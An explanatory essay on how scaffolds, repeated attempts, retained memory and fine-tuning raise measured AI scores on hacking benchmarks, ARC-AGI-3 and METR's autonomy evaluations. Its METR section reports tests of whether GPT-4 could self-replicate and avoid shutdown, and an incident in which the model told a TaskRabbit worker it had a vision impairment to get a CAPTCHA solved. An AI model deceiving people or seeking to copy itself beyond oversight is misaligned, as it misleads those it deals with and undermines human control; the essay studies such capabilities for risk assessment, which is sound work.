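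Reading an agent's attempts can reveal progress that the score doesn't reflect. This happened with SWE-Lego's 8B model, whose main reason for failure changed several times during training. An agent that used to fail at the third step and now fails at the thirtieth may still score zero, but the run is worth continuing.

An evaluator can't tell from a training curve what would have happened with a different reward or a few demonstrations, so they have to try them. If the model learns to imitate twenty good examples and still never succeeds in tens of thousands of its own attempts, a lack of early reward is much less likely to explain the failure.

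## Hacking benchmarks retested by outsiders

When an attempt to elicit a capability fails, the easiest thing to change is the test set-up around the model, because that requires no training. In 2024, two outside teams changed the set-up of published hacking benchmarks and got far higher scores. The models are old now, but the teams published enough detail to separate the effect of a better set-up from the effect of switching models.

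### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. In some of them, the model reads a short program with a deliberate flaw and must supply an input that triggers the flaw. Meta generated most of the programs at random, so models couldn't have memorised the answers. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every challenge. The best score was 0.05 on buffer overflows, a type of memory error, and 0.24 on a more varied set called advanced memory corruption. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

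Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with only the answer, in a fixed format, with no room to reason. Their own scaffold, Project Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps to reason at length, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger. They also gave it up to 20 separate attempts at each challenge. The best scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

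The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 compares the same weights, since both scores belong to GPT-4 Turbo. The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 compares different models, because the 0.24 belonged to a model that Glazunov and Brand didn't retest. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's test.

For GPT-4 Turbo alone, the scores were:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
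| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On memory corruption, the score with Meta's own prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.32 because Glazunov and Brand added to the scoring a standard tool that detects memory errors more consistently. They also found that some of the generated programs had an unintended shortcut that made them easy to crash. The last column shows the scores without that shortcut.

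On buffer overflows, the scaffold accounted for most of the gain, since one attempt in Naptime beat 20 attempts with Meta's prompt by a wide margin. On memory corruption, the scaffold helped little on a single attempt and showed an advantage only over many attempts. The gain was 23 points when both sides had 20 attempts, the scoring was improved and the shortcut was removed, less than half the headline gain of 52 points.

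GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved on buffer overflows, scoring 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime when given 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model must already be fairly capable to chain several tool calls together. But even these specialists' careful retest at first missed a large gain in another model. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 in the same test after they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but published no such result.

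Glazunov and Brand overturned Meta's scores, but their view of the practical danger in 2024 was fairly close to Meta's. They thought AI tools needed substantial progress before they could help much in a security researcher's daily work, where nobody guarantees that a flaw exists or shows where to look.

### Four scores on InterCode-CTF

The second benchmark grew out of *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing models that can run their code and see the result. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of its database questions correctly in a single turn and 73.7% with up to ten turns. The ten-turn test ended as soon as an answer was right, so some of the gain came from extra guesses.

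InterCode-CTF applies the same framework to 100 capture-the-flag challenges from picoCTF, a site for high-school students. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), of the research group Palisade Research, list the main results in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*:

| Team | Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
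| EnIGMA, September 2024 | Not listed | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 | 95% |

EnIGMA is a scaffold that gives the model interactive security tools. Palisade used simpler methods and still scored higher, but the scores can't be compared directly.

Palisade left out 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed online resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could interpret images, and one had an outdated answer. DeepMind dropped all of these and several others. Removing broken tasks is sensible, but it raises the percentage. If Palisade's 15 excluded tasks counted as failures, its score would be 81%, nine points above EnIGMA's. Later teams have used 91, 90 and 79 of the 100 tasks, so a percentage on this benchmark means little without the number of tasks.

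Palisade also didn't rerun Gemini 1.0, so the rise from 29% to 95% can't show whether DeepMind underestimated its model. One hint that it did is that DeepMind's researchers noticed their agents often had the right action among their options but didn't rank it first. Repeated attempts can partly solve that problem.

### What the same weights gained

The useful comparisons test one model on the same tasks twice. Palisade made several by running something close to the original set-up before improving it. Other teams have since published more.

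| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 attempts instead of 1 | 40 of 85 | 53 of 85 |
| GPT-4o | 10 attempts instead of 1 | 26 of 85 | 43 of 85 |
| GPT-4o | New scaffold, 5 attempts | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Up to 8 chip-hours of extra effort | 58% | Over 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 41.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.4% |

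With the model held fixed, GPT-4o's scores differ by 62 points, more than the 55 points between the original 40% result and Palisade's 95%. Using a newer model doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than GPT-4 in the original set-up.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports an improved score of 92% for GPT-4o after five weeks of work. It compares this with an earlier score of 40% that it also attributes to GPT-4o, but that score was GPT-4's. The correct baseline is Palisade's own score of 26 out of 85.

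Repeated attempts alone raised the share of tasks GPT-4 solved from 47% to 62%. With a 47% chance of solving each task, GPT-4 would have solved over 99% of them within ten independent attempts. In practice, it solved some tasks nearly every time, others only occasionally, and many never.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes in which two open models had ten attempts at each of 79 InterCode tasks. One model solved 39 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model had such mixed results on 45. A single failure on these tasks, about half the benchmark, was therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do them. The uncertainty in the average success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough to estimate an average, but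 an attacker who needs only one success would still benefit from more attempts.

Extra attempts account for less than half of GPT-4o's gain. It solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the old set-up and 79 with five in the new one, so the new scaffold and prompts account for at least 36 of the extra tasks. The old set-up showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade showed it the full history with up to 3,500 characters per result, raised the limit from 10 turns to 30, and installed tools that the model had tried to use. It also made the model write its reasoning before each action and write a plan once, before the twelfth turn.

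Palisade then took its best agent, which solved 81 tasks, and undid one change at a time:

| Change undone | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Fixed output format | 73 |
| 30 turns, cut back to 10 | 77 |
| Extra installed packages | 78 |
| Planning step | 78 |
| Planning by o1-preview, replaced by GPT-4o | 79 |

Removing the output format, which ensured that the scaffold could read the model's commands, caused the largest loss. The model could presumably still work out what to do on some of the tasks it then failed, but it wrote its commands in a form the scaffold couldn't read. Gpt-oss-120b probably lost many points on software tasks for a similar reason.

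These losses add up to 20 tasks, well short of 36. Palisade credits the written reasoning most but never removed it to measure its effect. The changes can also substitute for one another, since a model with a good plan needs fewer turns. Nobody can therefore divide the gain neatly between tools, turns and prompting.

Palisade's figure probably overstates its agent's ability somewhat, because the team improved the agent over several weeks by reading records of attempts on the same 85 tasks. In March 2025, Palisade entered the same kind of agent in a public contest with 20 new challenges, and it solved 14. Four other agents each solved 19, including Anthropic's Claude Code, which Palisade had modified only by giving it new instructions.

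Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* by developing their methods on 54 InterCode tasks and testing them on 36 others. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.58 with one attempt, and their methods raised that score by more than 40% for under $36 of computing. The best method, which let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, beat repeated attempts with the same instructions. Even a pass@k score that allows many attempts can therefore understate what an attacker would achieve.

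Seah and colleagues found little difference when they tried new prompts, removed single tools or doubled the limit on how much text the model could process. Their agents already had a reasonable scaffold, and when the agents lost the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line instead. The biggest gains in these cases came from repairing a poor set-up, so small changes to an adequate one shouldn't be expected to help as much.

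### Memorised answers and harder tests

The InterCode challenges had been public for years, and Palisade became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right. Seven of those tasks could be solved in a turn or two, but the other two took longer. In another case, an agent used a web address from a task it hadn't been shown.

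Palisade concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that the gains from better scaffolds were real. That seems right for GPT-4o, because its weights contained the same memorised answers before and after the scaffolds improved. Even if all nine successes were memorised and none was among the 26 tasks GPT-4o solved at first, its total would still have risen to 70. Contamination is a bigger problem for comparisons between models, and Palisade thinks it may partly explain why OpenAI's models did better than Gemini.

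Newer work suggests that published challenges do overstate models' ability. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents in contests while they were running. GPT-4.1 solved about 7% of the live challenges in three attempts, against 17% on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of university-level challenges. Some of that gap may be because the live contests were harder. Meta's randomly generated programs avoid the problem with published challenges, so the buffer-overflow result is the cleaner of the two 2024 cases.

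The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level challenges, even with ten attempts and 30 rounds of tool use each. The challenges were different from Palisade's and may have been harder, so this score isn't directly comparable with Palisade's 92%. But OpenAI also reported that the model sometimes filled its context by printing large files, which Palisade's limit on the length of results prevents.

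Better scaffolds helped less on hard tasks in 2024. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, August 2024) reported that the best models solved only challenges that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The effect of the four scaffolds it tested depended on the model. A fuller terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

By 2026, these puzzles no longer separated strong models from weak ones very well. GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all of a hard version of Cybench, and evaluators had moved to tests on real software. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, in which agents reproduce known flaws in real projects, and 93 on CVE-Bench with one attempt. Effort still affects scores on tasks much harder than the puzzles. On ExploitGym, a test of complete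 exploits, the same model scored 25 with a two-hour limit and 35 with six hours.

### Why a poor set-up also limits fine-tuning

Most of these gains came without changing the weights, but they also affect how to interpret failed fine-tuning. If the training environment makes success impossible, more training in it won't help.

Glazunov and Brand gave models 20 attempts at Meta's buffer-overflow test using Meta's prompt, and every success they saw was partial. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only full solutions would have had nothing to reward, much like the training of Sun and colleagues' model on its puzzles. The flat learning curve would have looked like a limit of the model, even though GPT-4 Turbo's first attempts in Naptime scored 0.71.

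Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem earlier, when researchers collect the examples. Zhuo and colleagues kept only successful recordings for CTF-Dojo, so a challenge that neither model could solve added no training examples. *Cyber-Zero* reports that hints were crucial because the model playing the contestant rarely succeeded without them. To save computing, Zhuo and colleagues also dropped Cyber-Zero recordings longer than 32,768 tokens, which removed the longest examples of sustained work.

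A missing tool can cap an agent's score. In a second public contest in 2025, about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. Its three agents solved five, three and two challenges, while another team's agent solved 20. A model trained in Palisade's scaffold would not have solved much more than the remaining third, whatever the learning rate.

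Faulty environments cause subtler problems. Seah and colleagues searched their records for signs of technical trouble, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. During training, those four attempts would have earned no reward, however good the model's approach was.

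OpenAI's hacking training for gpt-oss-120b, which used a simple scaffold, may have hit a milder version of this ceiling. One way to check is to run a stronger model in the same environment before training the weaker one. If the stronger model also fails, the environment may be at fault. As a related precaution, Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every Cybench task. This proves that each task can be solved, but not that a model can solve it with the tools and turns it is given.

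## ARC-AGI-3, where the scaffold changed the verdict on the same model

A missing tool usually leaves traces in an agent's records, such as failed commands. Lost memory is harder to notice, because an agent that has forgotten what it worked out looks much like one that never understood it. In 2026, lost memory made some of the strongest models look nearly helpless on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that ordinary people can finish.

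### The games and the scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released the games in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out both and plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

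The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, it compares the model's number of moves with that of a middling human player among those who finished the level:

level score = (human moves / model moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes ten times as many moves as the person gets 1% for that level. Later levels have more weight, so in a six-level game the first level counts for 1/21 of the total and the last for 6/21. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. Under these rules, a model that finishes only the first level, at the slowest permitted pace, scores about 0.2% for the game. A model with a total below 1% may therefore still have passed a level.

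Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize reserves another 55, the semi-private set, for official tests of commercial models, and a further 55 for a competition. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### 36% on the first day

On launch day, the AI company Symbolica published a score of 36.08% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the public games, with 113 of 182 levels passed and seven games finished (*From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In Symbolica's scaffold, one copy of the model directs four others that explore, form theories, test them and play. The directing copy sees only short summaries of the game, so its memory doesn't fill up with pictures of the board. The run cost $1,005. Symbolica compared it with an official run of the same model that cost $8,900 and scored 0.25%.

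Those two scores come from different games, because ARC Prize takes its official scores from the semi-private set. They also depend on the version of the scoring rules, which may be why ARC Prize's April paper lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50% instead of 0.25%. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, rescored Symbolica's run under newer rules and got 39.0%.

Symbolica also had a head start because ARC Prize had released three of the games in a 2025 preview, and Symbolica's scaffold had solved all three before launch. But familiarity with them doesn't explain the total, since the scaffold scored only about 17% and 7% on two of the three when it played the full set.

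Fox and colleagues at Duke University provide a fairer baseline for Opus 4.6. They ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which can write files and run code, and had it play the public games with at most 500 moves each. Their reported gains imply a score between 21% and 27% without any special memory. Most of the jump from under 1% to 36% therefore didn't need a scaffold as elaborate as Symbolica's.

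### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. The result puzzled the company because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved an old problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold.

Before it replies, GPT-5.6 Sol writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see. The official scaffold discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. ARC Prize told models in its prompt that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but didn't warn them that their hidden reasoning wouldn't.

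The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 boards. Even the shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents reliably finished took more than 150 moves. By the end of such a game, the official scaffold would have dropped nearly three-quarters of the model's history.

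OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

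This is a much cleaner same-weights comparison than Symbolica's. The games were the same, the model had no new tools, and nobody told it anything about how to play. Its score nearly tripled when it could see its own earlier thinking and a summary of its earlier moves. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the published comparison changes both settings at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

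GPT-4o had a milder form of the same handicap on InterCode-CTF, where the old set-up showed it only its last five actions. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model could easily miss such a fault. OpenAI grew suspicious because it knew what else GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but a score of 7.8% would have looked normal for a model that nobody had yet trained as an agent.

### How the failures looked in the records

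ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and reasoning records from earlier models and attributed the failures to the models. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, often had the right idea but never committed to it. In one game it noticed that its moves were mirrored, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble turning its observations into a theory.

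A model would also behave that way if it could no longer see why it had settled on a theory a few moves earlier. GPT-5.5 later averaged 24.0% on the public games in Fox and colleagues' coding agent, which suggests that it could form workable theories when it kept more of its history. The official 0.43% comes from the semi-private games, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Lost memory doesn't explain every failure in those records. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what a click did, then kept that idea throughout the second level and never recovered.

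Anyone who reads an agent's records to find out why it failed also needs to know what the model could see at each step. If the records include reasoning the model could no longer see, a memory fault can look like poor judgement.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts:

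| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This time the same organisation ran both tests on the same hidden games, so the gap cannot be explained by easier games or by OpenAI testing its own model. The best run in the provider's scaffold also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column are probably noise.

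In the standard scaffold, Astra's score depended heavily on how long it thought, but in the provider's scaffold, thinking time hardly mattered. An evaluator with only the standard scores would have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play at all.

Astra also did twice as well in the standard scaffold with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possibility is that a model with private reasoning switched off puts its reasoning in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. At low effort, the model would do some of that reasoning in private, and the scaffold would discard it.

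The 62.7% is also evidence about what the standard scaffold measures. Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the same conditions. The standard scaffold rewards both understanding the games and keeping good notes, so Astra's gain may come partly from each.

People soon mixed up the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* still makes the mistake easy, since it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the scaffold. The same column has several open-weight models in single figures, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash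 at 5.81% in October, but these scores don't establish the limit of what those weights can do.

### Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%

The gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looks even larger. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16%, the record when it appeared in July. ARC Prize had little time and tested only the High effort setting.

Outsiders then got almost perfect scores from the same model. NVIDIA reports 100% with AVO, an agent system first built to speed up low-level programs for its chips. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that stores every board in a text file and lets the model search it with code. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

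Both results come from the public games, judging by the number of games reported in Strands Agents' account and in FullStack's article *NVIDIA's AVO*, while the official 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. ARC Prize's April paper calls the public games "materially easier", but its current testing policy calls them harder. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a difference of 5.5 points. The choice of games is therefore unlikely to account for much of a 70-point rise.

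The bigger worry is that Opus 5's training data could have included descriptions of the solutions, because people had been discussing the public games online since March, four months before the model came out. The engineers who built the outside scaffolds could also study the games. Astra's result on hidden games makes it plausible that most of Opus 5's gain is real, but only running the same scaffolds on the semi-private set would show whether it is.

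### Whose ability a scaffold shows

ARC Prize tested models in a bare scaffold because it wants to measure how well a model copes with something new, and an engineer can put part of the solution into the scaffold. To show this, it published a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a human player's recorded moves. Any model would get that score, because the model contributes nothing.

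ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three preview games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% with no scaffold to 97.1% with the Duke team's. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The first game wasn't one of the three preview games, so the scaffold did carry over to an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize takes the results as evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but they show only that carry-over was unreliable.

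François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, later took a narrower position in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both scaffolds. It uses the standard scaffold to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the provider's to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

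That seems sensible, though the minimal conditions didn't quite match those of the human testers. The testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, as ARC Prize points out, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

The score with the minimal scaffold is the less useful one for somebody deciding whether to release a model's weights, because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works, including one that a stranger published. The attacker gets a working agent even if the scaffold's author supplied some of the insight, and anyone can use that insight once it's public. But insight into one set of games won't help the attacker with anything else, so a near-perfect score from a scaffold written for these games would be little evidence of whether the model could, for instance, run a long hacking operation.

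### Removing an obstacle or adding help

To judge how far a gain would carry over to other tasks, it helps to ask where the added material came from. If the model produced it or had already seen it, the old scaffold was an obstacle. If a person worked it out in advance, the new scaffold is adding help. Fox and colleagues tested enough variants of their scaffold to separate some of these effects:

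| Change to the scaffold | What the model gains | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning, summarise old moves | Its own earlier thoughts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Save every move and board in a file | Its own observations | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 41.2% |
| Let it run Python as well as search that file | A general tool | GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 38.3% |
| Swap in WorldModeler, a scaffold built for the games | Its author's strategy | GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 45.1% |

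Retained reasoning is the clearest case of removing an obstacle, because the model gets back only its own work. The log file in the second row is nearly as clear a case, because it holds nothing the model hadn't already seen. Fox and colleagues compared the same coding agent with and without the file, over five runs each. The file is a better memory than any person has, and one game's log ran to more than 320,000 lines.

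Storing the past in a file isn't enough by itself. When GPT-5.5 could read the file but couldn't search it or run code, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the full coding agent without a file. Adding Python raised the score more than any other single change. Running code is a real advantage that the human testers didn't have, but it isn't specific to these games, and any serious attacker would provide it.

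WorldModeler, a different kind of scaffold, has about 600 lines of instructions for the model to build and keep updating a simulator of each game, along with helper scripts and two assistant agents. Its single run scored about four points more than the average for Fox and colleagues' scaffold, which has a prompt of around 30 lines. The margin of error on that average is 3.5 points, so the simulator strategy may have added very little. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote a simulator without being told to. In a maze game with two blocks to steer, it used one to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% on this game in all five runs with the log file, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

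Changing the model while keeping the scaffold is another way to check which of them produced the score. With Fox and colleagues' scaffold and the same limit of 500 moves, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1%, counting the better of two runs per game, and GPT-5.5 scored 60.1%, counting the best of five. If the scaffold had contained the solutions, both models would have scored about the same.

The log file also helped on NetHack, a dungeon game unrelated to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, and its best score averaged 24.5% with the file and 13.5% without it, on a scale based on how likely a human at that stage would be to win. The file made only a modest difference in the first game and helped more as there was more to remember.

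That pattern suggests that an evaluator should suspect lost memory when a task depends on recalling much earlier events. On two ARC-AGI-3 games where the current board largely reveals the rules, Fox and colleagues' agents did well with or without the file. The big differences came in games where a player has to recall what happened much earlier. Changing the scaffold may do little on tasks where the agent can reread everything it needs. Fixing a bug in a codebase is often such a task, because the files remain available throughout. METR has also found cases in its own checks where extra effort changed little.

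Lost memory would also undermine reinforcement learning, as the poor set-ups on the hacking benchmarks would have. Any improvement might come mostly from the model learning to write better notes. An evaluator can test for the problem before any training by giving the agent a fact on its first turn and asking for it a hundred turns later. If the agent can't answer, a score of zero on a long task is very weak evidence of what the model can't do.

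## METR's checks, where extra effort changed little

Most of the retests so far raised a low estimate, often by a lot. But several estimates stayed low despite a fair amount of extra work, and much of the evidence for that comes from METR.

### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power, set up copies of itself and avoid being shut down. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the versions ARC tested were "ineffective" at replicating themselves.

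Parts of the work succeeded. Once, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC couldn't fine-tune the model it tested, and it never saw the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

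ARC's team did part of that later in the year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. The released GPT-4 did better than the early version, as OpenAI had expected, but not by enough to change the overall result. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider then rebuilt the experiment. The new agent completed every task that ARC's agents had and also created a Bitcoin wallet, but it got less far than one of ARC's agents at installing a language model.

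Newer models and better tests didn't overturn the finding either. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports no successes in 100 trials on replication tasks, although the model completed some of the steps. METR (2026) re-estimated the original GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Most people would need far longer than 3.5 minutes to rent a server and get a language model running on it.

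So the 2023 estimate has held up well, but these retests mostly changed the scaffold, the tasks or the model. None included the fine-tuning by outside evaluators that OpenAI had said was necessary.

### What training and scaffolds each added

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much further effort could raise an agent's score. It compared the raw version of GPT-4, which had learned to continue text but had no training as an assistant, with two versions that OpenAI had trained further and released in March and June 2023. All three ran in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python.

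METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. First, it switched to OpenAI's own message format for calling tools. It then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions, so that the agent could propose eight actions at each step and take the one this copy rated highest.

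The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, a simple machine-learning experiment and questions from GAIA. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Basic, with examples in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
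| June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 | All tools, plus rated actions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training helped a lot, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added eight points, which wasn't statistically significant. If the two error bars were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, so the experiment doesn't show that scaffolds are useless. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned the model to act as one.

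Both gains may be overstated. METR dropped some task families on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which favours tasks where agents of about that strength differ. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more work might have narrowed the 25-point gap.

Other limits could make the eight points too low. Questions and estimation puzzles carried about 61% of the weight, so the test measured long, independent work less than the word "agent" suggests. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning. It used this to train the copy that rated actions, but never trained the model that proposed them on examples of good agent work. The eight points therefore reflect a better scaffold and a better way of choosing between actions. They provide almost no evidence of how GPT-4 would have responded to the kind of training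 that later transformed the Qwen models. METR's summary of the work said that significantly better results were likely, especially for someone with access to the weights.

The experiment also shows that a scaffold can easily make an agent perform worse. METR ran two popular open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model.

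### The safety margin

METR used these results to support a safety margin. In its example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) advises a developer to test the model, raise its score to allow for possible gains from later work, and compare the result with the danger threshold. The size of the allowance should depend on the decision the test informs. A developer that keeps the weights secure has to allow for its own improvements before the next test, while one that publishes them has to allow for anyone's fine-tuning.

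The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by the time a person needs, from level 0 (one to four minutes) to level 6 (64 to 256 hours). Each level covers tasks about four times as long as the one below. The evaluator adds up the average success rates on all the levels to get L, then converts it to hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that always completes tasks shorter than 15 minutes, completes 95% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and fails at everything longer has an L of 2.95 and an H of about one hour. METR suggested that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in the scale of training. It called this a very conservative bound and did not specify the size of the margin for models scoring above one hour. The March 2024 gains can't simply be added to H, because they were measured as success rates on a different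 set of tasks.

METR also considers it "moderately good evidence" that nobody else could make huge gains without a large effort if a developer's team can't greatly improve a model in a month. It cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, or that general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy. The Qwen models are an example of the second possibility.

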